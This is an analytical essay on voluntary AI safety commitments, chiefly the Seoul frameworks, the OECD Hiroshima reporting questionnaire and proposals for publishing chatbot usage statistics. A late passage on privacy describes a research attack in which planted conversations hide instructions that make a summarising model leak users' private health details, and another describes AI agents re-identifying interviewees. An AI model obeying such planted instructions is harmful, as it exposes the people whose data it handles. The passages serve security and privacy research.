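In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks, including one from xAI that was still a draft. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, and the other two from Magic and Nvidia. The count was still twelve when METR updated its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025.

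Six signatories had published nothing that METR would count, even partly: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some reviewers also count IBM and Samsung as failures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures out of twenty and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had met the commitments.

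Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework in July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, because those customers choose their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, since Mistral had promised to assess its own models and Meta published a framework while releasing downloadable models.

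A company could publish its document on time without keeping the whole promise. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had failed on at least one component. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the policy researcher Lisa Soder complained at the summit about frameworks in which companies wrote that they "may decide" to share information with governments. In the same article, Cohere's Sara Hooker said her company had concentrated on privacy, security and languages, while others had written about more distant dangers. Hooker wished policymakers luck in reconciling the answers and welcomed the standard questions that the G7 was introducing.

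### What reviewers found missing

The most detailed review is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It scored all twelve documents on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A document combining the best passage on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 54%.

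The low totals partly reflect a deliberately high standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They also judged only what the documents promise, so a company with good practices but a thin document would score poorly. The reviewers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The individual findings are more useful than the totals because several concern things the Seoul text asked for. Outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help is meaningful. OpenAI did better on AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

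Companies also made a weaker promise to stop in their frameworks than they had in Seoul. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system under some conditions. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not cover a model if a competitor's was already as dangerous. No company scored above 50% on this criterion.

Anthropic and G42 made the firmest commitments to share information with trusted actors. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection, and G42 promised to give the UAE government more detail than it gave the public. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less for sharing information with governments and other developers. OpenAI scored 10%, because it mentioned working with governments without specifying what it would tell them. None of the twelve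 promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

The Future of Life Institute likewise found in 2026 that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. It grades frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, which makes their agreement less surprising. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

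### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one 22 days later and a fuller version on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI and first reported by TIME. Google replied that it was keeping them. It named three outside testers and said it had also given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), though only after release.

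Google's timing didn't clearly breach the Seoul commitments, which set a deadline for the framework but not for reports on individual models. Google could also argue that the release, which it had called "experimental", didn't count as deployment, a term the commitments don't define. That is a poor excuse for a model the company had already offered to all its free users.

Google's omission of the testers' names is harder to defend. Signatories promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, if they do. Belfield had argued months earlier that naming testers would reveal little of commercial value and create almost no danger, and Google eventually named them to a journalist. The letter made three requests of Google, each of which would close a gap in the Seoul text: to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for reports, and to name testers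 each time.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

The signatories reserved the right to change their approach, provided they explained the change publicly. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that the company had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It had also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify". xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft a month after releasing Grok 4, a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind replaced a benchmark for dangerous acceleration of AI research, such as twice the pace of 2020–2024, with a comparison to unspecified "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

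Anthropic did explain a larger change it made in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, and to pause if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The company now separates the steps it expects to take from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. This position is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop, which made no exception for competitors' behaviour.

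In exchange, Anthropic now publishes risk reports that explain why it considers the remaining danger justified. It redacts details such as training methods and the names of some partners, which is an example of the proportionality test being applied. It also aims to have outsiders review the reports. According to Anthropic's record of changes, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has been able to request such a review since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers.

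In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic would not keep. It noted that the new reports still rely largely on the company's own word, and worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Meanwhile, laws in California and the European Union had begun to require safety frameworks from large developers.

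### Risks a developer foresees, not use it observes

The Seoul commitments mention use twice. Companies should consider "foreseeable use and misuse" when they assess risks, which they can do by imagining what people might try. Companies also reaffirm the White House promise to report appropriate and inappropriate uses, which concerns how a system is meant to be used. The commitments don't require companies to count what their users do, even for severe risks. For example, a company can set a threshold for help with biological weapons in its safety framework without disclosing how many people have asked for such help.

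More ordinary harms mostly fall outside the frameworks. A chatbot that sends voters to the wrong polling place, or that lonely people come to depend on, is unlikely to approach a threshold set for mass casualties. Developers could still find dangers they had not thought of by studying records of use, but nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for having a process to look for new kinds of risk after release.

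Under the second version of Google DeepMind's framework, monitoring after release was to draw on incidents of misuse and on statistics from the company's own monitoring. Those statistics would have informed its safety decisions, but the company did not promise to publish them. Google DeepMind cut this list of sources in the third version and kept only the phrase "post-market monitoring".

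## The Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting framework

After Seoul, each company wrote its safety framework in its own format, and reviewers needed dozens of criteria to compare them. The G7 countries instead chose a fixed set of questions that organisations answer in public. The questions come from a code of conduct that the G7 wrote in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which it launched at its summit in Japan that year.

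### Eleven actions without signatories

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for organisations that build the most advanced systems. Eight of them closely match the eight White House commitments, including those on red-teaming and the climate crisis. The other three are to disclose policies for managing risk, help develop technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

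The G7 reused much of the White House's wording on public reporting, including the request for "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". It added that developers should keep their reports up to date and make them clear enough for users to interpret a system's output.

The G7 also asked developers to watch for misuse after release, document reported incidents, and disclose privacy policies that cover users' prompts. But developers don't have to publish what they observe, so the public still doesn't learn what people are asking AI systems.

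The code has no list of signatories, so nobody reading it in 2023 could tell which firms had adopted it. The G7 governments called on organisations to follow the code while governments worked on more detailed rules. In Börkey and Lévêque's terms, it is a public voluntary scheme.

In the code, the G7 promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations followed it. But the G7 has no permanent staff, and its presidency passes to a different country every year, so it needed another body to run a long-term scheme. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers turned to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies that had adopted its own AI principles in 2019. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), businesses, academics and civil society groups contributed to a draft questionnaire, and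 20 organisations from ten countries tested it that summer.

### Who may report and what the OECD checks

The first version of the reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It had 39 questions in seven sections, on identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD's guide, *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, estimates that it takes three to four hours to complete. That seems low, since the longest report in the first round ran to 60 pages.

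Organisations can report even if they only use other companies' AI. Their country must belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, a related intergovernmental group, or have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an assessment by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out that this rule excludes organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process. One of the 13 is the United Arab Emirates, home to two signatories of the Seoul commitments, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The rule also appears to exclude Chinese developers.

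The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full, under that organisation's name. OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it answered all the questions and that its links work. They do not "assess or verify the substance" of the answers, so the OECD could publish a description of a red-teaming programme that doesn't exist. The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

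Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear under the "HAIP Brand", a public list of names and logos. According to the OECD, a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD can remove an organisation that goes more than a year without a new report, ignores a follow-up request, or acts in a way that contradicts its report. But the OECD hasn't promised to look for contradictions, so this power doesn't amount to verification, and a journalist or a former employee would probably have to point one out.

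### The first round of reports

The OECD announced the first 19 reports in *A milestone in international AI transparency* in April 2025. The participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several Japanese telecoms companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. Amazon joined in October. By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not take part, although all three had signed the Seoul commitments.

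Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 of the reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers don't represent the whole industry. They disclose that Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which had submitted reports, and that one of the researchers had moved to Amazon by the time of publication.

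Some of the clearest benefits were inside the participating organisations. Answering the questions helped staff work out who was responsible for what, bring scattered policies together and notice gaps. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also mentions internal benefits that participants reported. A company could get most of these benefits by filling in the questionnaire without publishing it, although a publication date probably helps staff finish the work.

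Outside readers got less from the exercise because the reports were hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of specific models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use, while the rest took mixed or other approaches. A customer comparing two suppliers' red-teaming might find that one had described a single model and the other a general policy.

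Few organisations gave error rates or other numbers that would show whether their safeguards worked. Most also failed to distinguish practices already in place from those they were planning or testing. Bogen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" On privacy, for example, companies generally answered that they had policies, without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) likewise attributes some of the wide variation between reports to the unstructured form.

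The companies that faced the most public scrutiny and had the most staff to write answers sometimes gave the least detail. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is an extreme case. In 36 of its 39 answers, the company referred readers to its Transparency Hub, a section of its website. Asked how it defines and classifies risks, Anthropic said only where to find the relevant page. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question directly, explaining that the company tracks several categories of risk and scores its models' capabilities in each, and that a "High" score triggers extra safeguards.

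Anthropic's hub may well contain more than OpenAI's few paragraphs. But Anthropic can edit it at any time, so a reader who follows the links a year later may not see what the company relied on when it answered. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations answer in the form itself, even if that means copying and pasting, and briefly explain what each link contains.

They also recommend a mix of structured and open-ended questions, separate guidance for developers and deployers, more numbers, and a statement of which parts of a report an outsider has audited. The OECD adopted the first two recommendations in the next version of the framework.

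### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD (2026) tested version 2.0 of the reporting framework with organisations from seven countries, then launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026, with small and medium-sized companies particularly in mind. Industry helped develop the new questions. Microsoft, for instance, contributed to the OECD-led task force that developed them, according to IT Brief Australia.

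The new questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions, many of which have several parts. Respondents first state whether they are model developers, application developers (companies that build products on top of models), deployers or something else, and they can choose more than one role. Icons beside each question show which roles should answer it. The question about sources of training data, for example, is mainly for model developers, so a hospital that bought a chatbot no longer has to work out how to answer it.

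Many questions now start with checkboxes. An organisation describes how it finds risks by choosing from 17 listed practices, including outside red-teaming, incident reports and automated monitoring. The OECD also added a question on usage statistics, taken from the New Delhi commitments of 2026.

The first version had no questions about agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. In question 14 of the new version, organisations state whether they develop or deploy agents and tick the kinds of control they apply: limits on what an agent can do, human oversight, and monitoring or logging of its actions. They can also tick "Not currently implemented", which makes it unusually easy to report a gap.

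Other questions cover whether staff can interrupt an agent partway through a task, how an organisation monitors its agents' interactions with other agents, and whether it tells users when a system is acting for them, such as by making a purchase. These questions are sensible, but the tick-box answers omit a lot of detail. Two companies could both tick "human oversight" even if one requires a person to approve every purchase and the other requires approval only for purchases above $10,000.

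### A worked example: question 15

In question 15, the OECD asks whether an organisation publishes reports on its systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. It also asks whether non-technical readers can understand the reports. Both questions share one set of boxes (yes, no or not applicable), so a developer with thorough reports that only engineers can follow has to decide which question to answer.

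An organisation that answers yes then selects what its documents contain, such as summaries of safety evaluations, summaries of red-teaming results or plain-language explanations. The OECD requests links to the documents and asks how often the organisation usually updates them. The links may be optional, because the request for them lacks the asterisk that marks required questions.

Suppose a developer sells three models and has published red-teaming results for only one of them. It can truthfully tick the box for red-teaming results, because the OECD asks about documentation "for any of your AI products". A competitor that publishes results for all its models ticks the same box. A documented answer would show the difference, as in this invented example:

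| What a reader wants to know | Ticked boxes alone | Documented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company publish red-teaming results? | Yes, for at least one product | Yes, for the largest model but not the two smaller ones |
| What did the tests find? | No information | Testers got past the safeguards in 4% of attempts |
| Where is the model unreliable? | Documents may cover this | It makes mistakes about drug doses, so nobody should use it to prescribe |
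| Are the documents current? | The company usually updates them at major releases | The latest report came out on release day, and the company corrected it a month later |
| How does the company compare with 30 others? | Easy to count | Someone has to read 31 answers |

The company could also have made up the 4%, and the OECD's staff would confirm only that the link to the test worked. But a specific figure with a link gives a sceptical reader something to check.

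One of the OECD's checkboxes combines capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, and risk thresholds. Wang and colleagues counted four White House signatories that had described their models' capabilities but not their specific limitations. Those four might still tick the OECD's box, and someone who saw only the ticks couldn't tell them from companies that had described both.

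The open-ended question didn't guarantee a better answer. In 2025, the OECD gave organisations a similar list of contents and asked which items they published. Anthropic replied that "all of the information listed" was publicly available, and linked to its hub and a system card. This gave readers little more information than a ticked box. The reply was probably true, given Anthropic's full marks for public reporting under the White House commitments, but readers had to search the documents to confirm it.

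### Comparability against detail

Tick boxes are easy to count, and they also make gaps much easier to spot. A company with no outside testers would leave that box unticked, but in a long written answer it can avoid the subject and few readers will notice. A ticked box is also a factual claim that a former employee or a regulator could show to be false, whereas a sentence such as "we take a risk-based approach to testing" is almost impossible to disprove.

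The drawback of a checklist is that companies can see which answers look good. Nearly every box describes something a responsible organisation would do, and nobody verifies the answers, so companies have reason to interpret the questions loosely. A developer that tried outside red-teaming once can tick the same box as one that does it before every release. Ranking organisations by their number of ticks would reward those with the loosest interpretations. According to Bogen and colleagues, participants in the first round had already objected when University of Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

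The OECD replaced only some of the written answers with tick boxes. Organisations must still explain in their own words who decides whether to release a system and on what evidence, and how they set thresholds for severe risks, such as those in the Seoul commitments. Outsiders can't learn these things from a product's documentation, so losing this detail would have mattered more than losing it in question 15, where the documents are public.

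The compromise is therefore reasonable, and version 2.0 should give a much better picture of which practices are common across the industry. It is only a modest improvement for judging a single developer. The form has many fields for the tools and metrics an organisation uses, but hardly any for the results. The OECD also does not ask whether anyone has audited the answers. Because the questions have changed, readers will struggle to tell whether an organisation that reported in both rounds has improved its practices or only answered different questions.

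### Who has answered version 2.0

On 30 November 2026, the OECD's list contained 35 reports from the second round, 31 published on 2 October and four in November. With the 25 from the first round, there were 60 reports from 44 organisations. Sixteen of the reports published in October covered the second quarter of the year, so their answers may have been at least three months out of date when they appeared. The OECD has started to analyse the new answers in a series of articles, first *Inside AI risk management* and then *Governing agentic AI*.

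Sixteen organisations reported in both rounds, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google. Cohere took part for the first time. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, up from none in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. The French participants include RATP, the operator of the Paris metro, and several small firms, so the OECD has had some success reaching beyond the large developers.

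Meta, xAI and Mistral still haven't reported under the framework, although Mistral was one of 55 organisations that had pledged by the launch to complete the new questionnaire. Amazon made the same pledge, but its only report dates from October 2025. About 20 of the 55 had published a report by the end of November. The others can still do so, because the OECD accepts reports at any time, but they missed the 1 September deadline for its next review.

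## The 2024 proposal to report how people use AI

In August 2024, Nicholas proposed that governments fill a gap in the White House, Canadian and G7 voluntary commitments by asking companies to report how people use AI applications, particularly in high-risk fields such as health care, finance and education. Companies would ask experts in each field what information would help, and would publish their methods along with the figures. Nicholas addressed the proposal to lawmakers but asked them for guidelines and encouragement, not a statute. The OECD added its question on usage statistics almost two years after the proposal.

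In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues reached a similar view of the commitments by comparing six government policies with a list of 100 things a developer could disclose. The White House commitments matched seven items, only one of which concerned a model's distribution, use or effects. The G7 code matched twelve, including five in that category. Even a match in that category doesn't necessarily mean disclosing figures on actual use, because the category also includes a company's rules about what users may do.

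Nicholas limited his proposal to popular consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so it does not cover a good deal of AI use. He left out business products, which raise questions about customers' trade secrets, and downloadable models, which people can run on their own machines with no company watching.

### Why policymakers would want the figures

A regulator with limited staff needs to know how common each harm is, and intuition is a poor guide. When ChatGPT reached schools, parents and teachers expected a surge in cheating, but early research found that high school students were cheating no more than before. No company had released records of use at the time, so the researchers must have used other evidence, which shows that policymakers don't always need company data. Company records matter more when people would not admit to something in a survey or don't know that a chatbot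 misled them.

Policymakers also have to choose between conflicting goals. Nicholas's main example was Google's block on election questions in Gemini. The US agency that protects voting systems faces a related choice between writing guidance about chatbots' election answers and spending the same staff time addressing fake voting records and cloned voices of election officials. A count of election questions would help with both decisions, but they also depend on how often the answers were wrong and where people went for information after Gemini refused to help.

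Nicholas's third reason was that records of use can reveal harms nobody predicted and beneficial uses that a badly designed rule might stop.

Scholars of transparency often doubt that disclosure changes anything. They argue that nobody with power acts on the information, that companies use it for their own ends, or that nobody decided who was supposed to use it. Nicholas replied that lawmakers were drafting AI rules, that foundations were paying researchers to study AI, and that his proposal had a clear purpose, to better inform policy. This reasonably answers the complaint about purpose but is weaker on power, because lawmakers can lose interest and a published figure doesn't oblige anyone to act.

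### Data donation

Nicholas described three ways for outsiders to learn how people use AI. Users can donate their own records, companies can give researchers direct access, or companies can publish transparency reports.

Donation is the easiest to defend because users consent. However, its samples skew toward people willing to donate, and someone could pose as a researcher to collect private material.

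A company can build an API that lets researchers fetch users' records with the users' permission. This takes little effort for users and researchers, but the company controls which data it releases and could provide people's questions without the chatbot's answers. Users can also download their histories and give them to researchers, a right they have under European and Californian privacy laws. But companies often make the download option hard to find in the settings, and the file may contain far more than the user meant to share.

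Researchers who don't want to depend on the company can offer a browser extension that copies what the user sees. Extensions break when the company redesigns its website, work poorly with phone apps, and may attract legal threats. In 2021, Facebook shut down one such project, which New York University researchers had built to study political advertising. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the FTC, but the agency rebuked the company for using privacy as a pretext. Nicholas therefore wanted lawmakers to protect researchers who collect data in good faith and with users' permission.

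Researchers have since used donated chat histories to answer part of the question about medical advice that test scores leave open. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. They identified 15,555 conversations about health and had a Google model rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7. Depending on the country, 20.6% to 26.3% of these conversations contained at least one answer rated 3 or lower, which the researchers classed as high-risk.

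They then repeated the ratings, this time giving the Google model details that each user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Fitness advice, which had looked like one of the safest categories, became one of the riskiest, because fasting or heavy lifting can harm someone with an eating disorder or a history of surgery. Readers could not have seen this risk from a published count of fitness questions.

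These percentages don't describe all ChatGPT users in the four countries, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited donors through a crowdwork website and did not try to make the sample representative. They also relied on a model rather than a doctor to judge risk. One of them read 400 of the conversations and found a specific failing, such as a dangerous dose, in each of the 128 that the model had marked high-risk. That check gives some confidence in the high-risk ratings, but it doesn't show how many dangerous answers the model missed.

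### Direct access for researchers

With direct access, researchers could in principle study everyone's conversations, rather than a skewed sample from people who donate theirs or only what the company chooses to publish. But the people in those conversations have not agreed to take part. Nicholas pointed out that other industries have managed to share sensitive records: drug companies share clinical trial data with researchers, and utilities share records of electricity use without exposing their customers.

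For chatbots, he suggested that researchers could work in a "clean room", a secure system where they can analyse records without taking them away. Companies could also add random noise to the data, a method called differential privacy, or run queries on the researchers' behalf. He knew of no AI company that had tried any of these methods with outsiders, and he was unsure whether they would protect users well enough.

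In its 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran queries for METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. For each study, Claude answered the researchers' questions about each of roughly 250,000 conversations, such as what kind of guidance the person wanted. The researchers received the answers as categories and counts. According to Anthropic, the Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

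The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the studies only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and material that could help people break its rules, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. This meets one of Nicholas's conditions, that companies acting as gatekeepers to data shouldn't be able to censor research to protect their brand. He had also suggested that neutral outsiders approve the researchers and projects, but Anthropic chose groups it already knew, and its staff made the final decision about what data to share. The bibliography of *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) lists a G. Nicholas among the pilot's authors, so he appears to have helped carry out part of his own proposal.

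The pilot also showed that Claude's answers depend on how a researcher words a question, and that mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, the public collection of donated conversations. But WildChat's users are more casual than Claude's, and some questions that worked there later produced misleading categories. Anthropic discarded all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected bad wording. It also warned that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial, and the results will exaggerate harm.

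### Answering experts' questions or publishing what the data show

Transparency reports publish statistics on how people use AI without releasing their conversations. Nicholas described two ways to decide what goes into the reports. In the top-down approach, a company asks outside experts what they need to know and publishes that information. A health ministry, for example, would get figures suited to its work.

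In the bottom-up approach, the company groups similar conversations and publishes the most popular groups. This may reveal uses that no expert would have thought to ask about. Microsoft had used this approach and found that people relied on its Copilot chatbot more than on the Bing search engine for complex tasks. Nicholas doubted that such general findings would help policymakers much. The approach also tends to miss rare uses, even dangerous ones. If one conversation in 100,000 concerned a lethal home remedy, the topic would probably never appear in a list of popular groups.

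Nicholas recommended both approaches. He thought reports would be better at describing users' questions than chatbots' answers, because the answers change with the question's exact wording and the user's settings. But a health ministry that knows only the number of questions can't tell how many people received bad advice.

### Other designs for usage reports

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked companies to define each category of harmful output, explain how they detect it, and report how often it occurs. They also asked companies to analyse how well their filters and their enforcement against rule-breakers work.

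Their categories include unintended harm as well as deliberate misuse. People may rely on false legal or medical information, and some products produce harmful material that nobody requested. The image app Lensa, for instance, generated nude images of women who had uploaded ordinary photos of themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that companies could afford to do this because they need to examine only a sample. A model can pick out the conversations about medicine, and a doctor can then judge whether the advice was wrong. As an invented example, suppose reviewers find dangerous advice in 30 of 10,000 randomly sampled conversations, or 0.3%. A service with 100 million conversations a month would then have about 300,000 such cases a month. If its filters had caught 60,000 of them, they would be catching about one in five. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this kind of sampling because a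 count of detected violations leaves out everything the company failed to notice. Sampling works less well for rare harms. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would almost certainly not appear in a sample of 10,000.

Bommasani and colleagues based their proposed reports on the ones that social media companies publish. In 2010, Google began reporting government requests to remove content or hand over information, and by 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports. The best of these put everything in one place, follow a clear structure and explain the context. But the platforms choose what to include and measure it in different ways, so readers can't easily compare the reports. Bommasani and colleagues wanted an outside party to specify the contents, and every company to report the same items and explain its calculations.

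Bommasani and colleagues proposed their list of 100 disclosures as a common form. A company that wanted to withhold information would keep the item on the form and, where possible, explain why it was withholding it. The White House commitments have no such requirement. The form covers much more than use, including training data and energy consumption. When they filled in a sample report with the best existing disclosures from nine developers, they had nothing to enter for 18 items, including several on usage and impact.

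Stein and colleagues wanted governments to collect and link the information. A labour regulator investigating biased hiring would need to know which products contain a given model, how recruiters use those products, and which applicants suffered as a result. Different companies often hold this information. Duolingo, for example, built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4, so it knows things about its learners that OpenAI may not. Pratt and Tanjaya found in 2025 that when nobody has settled who should report, companies tend to say the responsibility is another company's. They suggested that the companies running applications collect the figures and that the model developers combine and publish them.

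| Proposal | What companies would report | Main audience | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas | How people use chatbots, especially in high-risk fields | Researchers, policymakers and the public | Records rarely show why someone asked |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | How often harmful output occurs and how well safeguards work | The public | Experts must judge samples, and rare harms escape them |
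| Bommasani and colleagues | 100 fixed items, from training data to social impact | The public | Companies can leave items blank |
| Stein and colleagues | Use by sector, place and purpose, plus misuse and incidents | Governments | Several companies hold parts of the answer |

The proposals by Nicholas and by Narayanan and Kapoor complement each other, because a company that counts only harms it has defined in advance will miss unexpected ones, and it won't know whether its AI's answers were any good if it counts only topics. Governments would need to be careful with misuse figures, though. Stein and colleagues warn that companies might look less hard for misuse if they had to report what they found.

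### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a researcher. The companies already have these conversations, and all six developers examined in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) use them to train their models. But sharing the conversations more widely creates more opportunities for leaks, and Nicholas worried that people might avoid useful applications if they feared strangers would read their chats.

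Removing names doesn't reliably keep people anonymous. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and linked six of the interviews to specific publications. Each attempt took an AI model with web search about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had redacted details as a courtesy rather than as a safeguard. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports that Li's method, when later applied to the whole collection, found 53 identifiable transcripts. Interviewees described their work at length, so the share of ordinary chats that can be identified could be quite different.

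Summaries can leak private details, though they are safer than transcripts. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of the tool that Anthropic used in its pilot. They assumed an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker plants conversations that the tool will group with the victim's, and hides instructions in them that make the summarising model repeat private details. In tests where the victims' conversations were synthetic, the attack revealed the disease in up to 65% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts.

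Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the attacker would not know the study's questions or dates in advance and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues answer that this audit doesn't rule out their attack, and that a dishonest researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, could know the details of a study beforehand. The attack would be hard to carry out on the real service, but the audit examined finished results, so it couldn't show what would happen if someone had planted conversations.

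The danger is much smaller for the summary statistics that Nicholas wanted in transparency reports. Annamalai and colleagues accept that fixed categories, which OpenAI uses in its research, give an attacker less to exploit than free-form summaries, although rare combinations of labels could still expose someone. Differential privacy would offer a formal guarantee against their attack, but it would also make the figures less accurate, often most of all for small groups, which may be the ones a health ministry worries about most.

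### Trade secrets, marketing and intent

Companies also fear that competitors will copy their products. Nicholas cites researchers at Berkeley who trained a model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. By his account, the model reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance and cost only $300 to train. This is a good reason not to publish large numbers of complete conversations, but it hardly justifies withholding statistics, such as the share of conversations about health, because nobody could train a rival chatbot on them.

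Competitors could still learn from the statistics where the customers are. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but argue that a few companies dominate the market, so consumers would benefit from more competition even if those companies did not. The reports could also embarrass companies whose safeguards work badly, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not see this as a reason against reporting, because the purpose of the reports is to find out whether safeguards work.

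Nicholas took more seriously the risk that these reports would become marketing. He dismissed Microsoft's 2024 transparency report as mostly marketing language and statistics without context. Questions from experts and published methods would help. So would the common form that Bommasani and colleagues proposed, because people would notice if a company left out an awkward subject. None of these measures would show that the figures were true. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel complains that "there is no independent source to corroborate" what companies publish. She helps lead the AI Observatory, a public collection of real conversations that could serve as a partial check.

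It is hard to tell people's intent from a conversation, and no method fully solves this, but researchers can ask them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people who had obtained them through their European right of access, then asked them what they mainly used ChatGPT for. A company could survey a sample of its users in the same way.

### Which of the 2024 findings no longer hold

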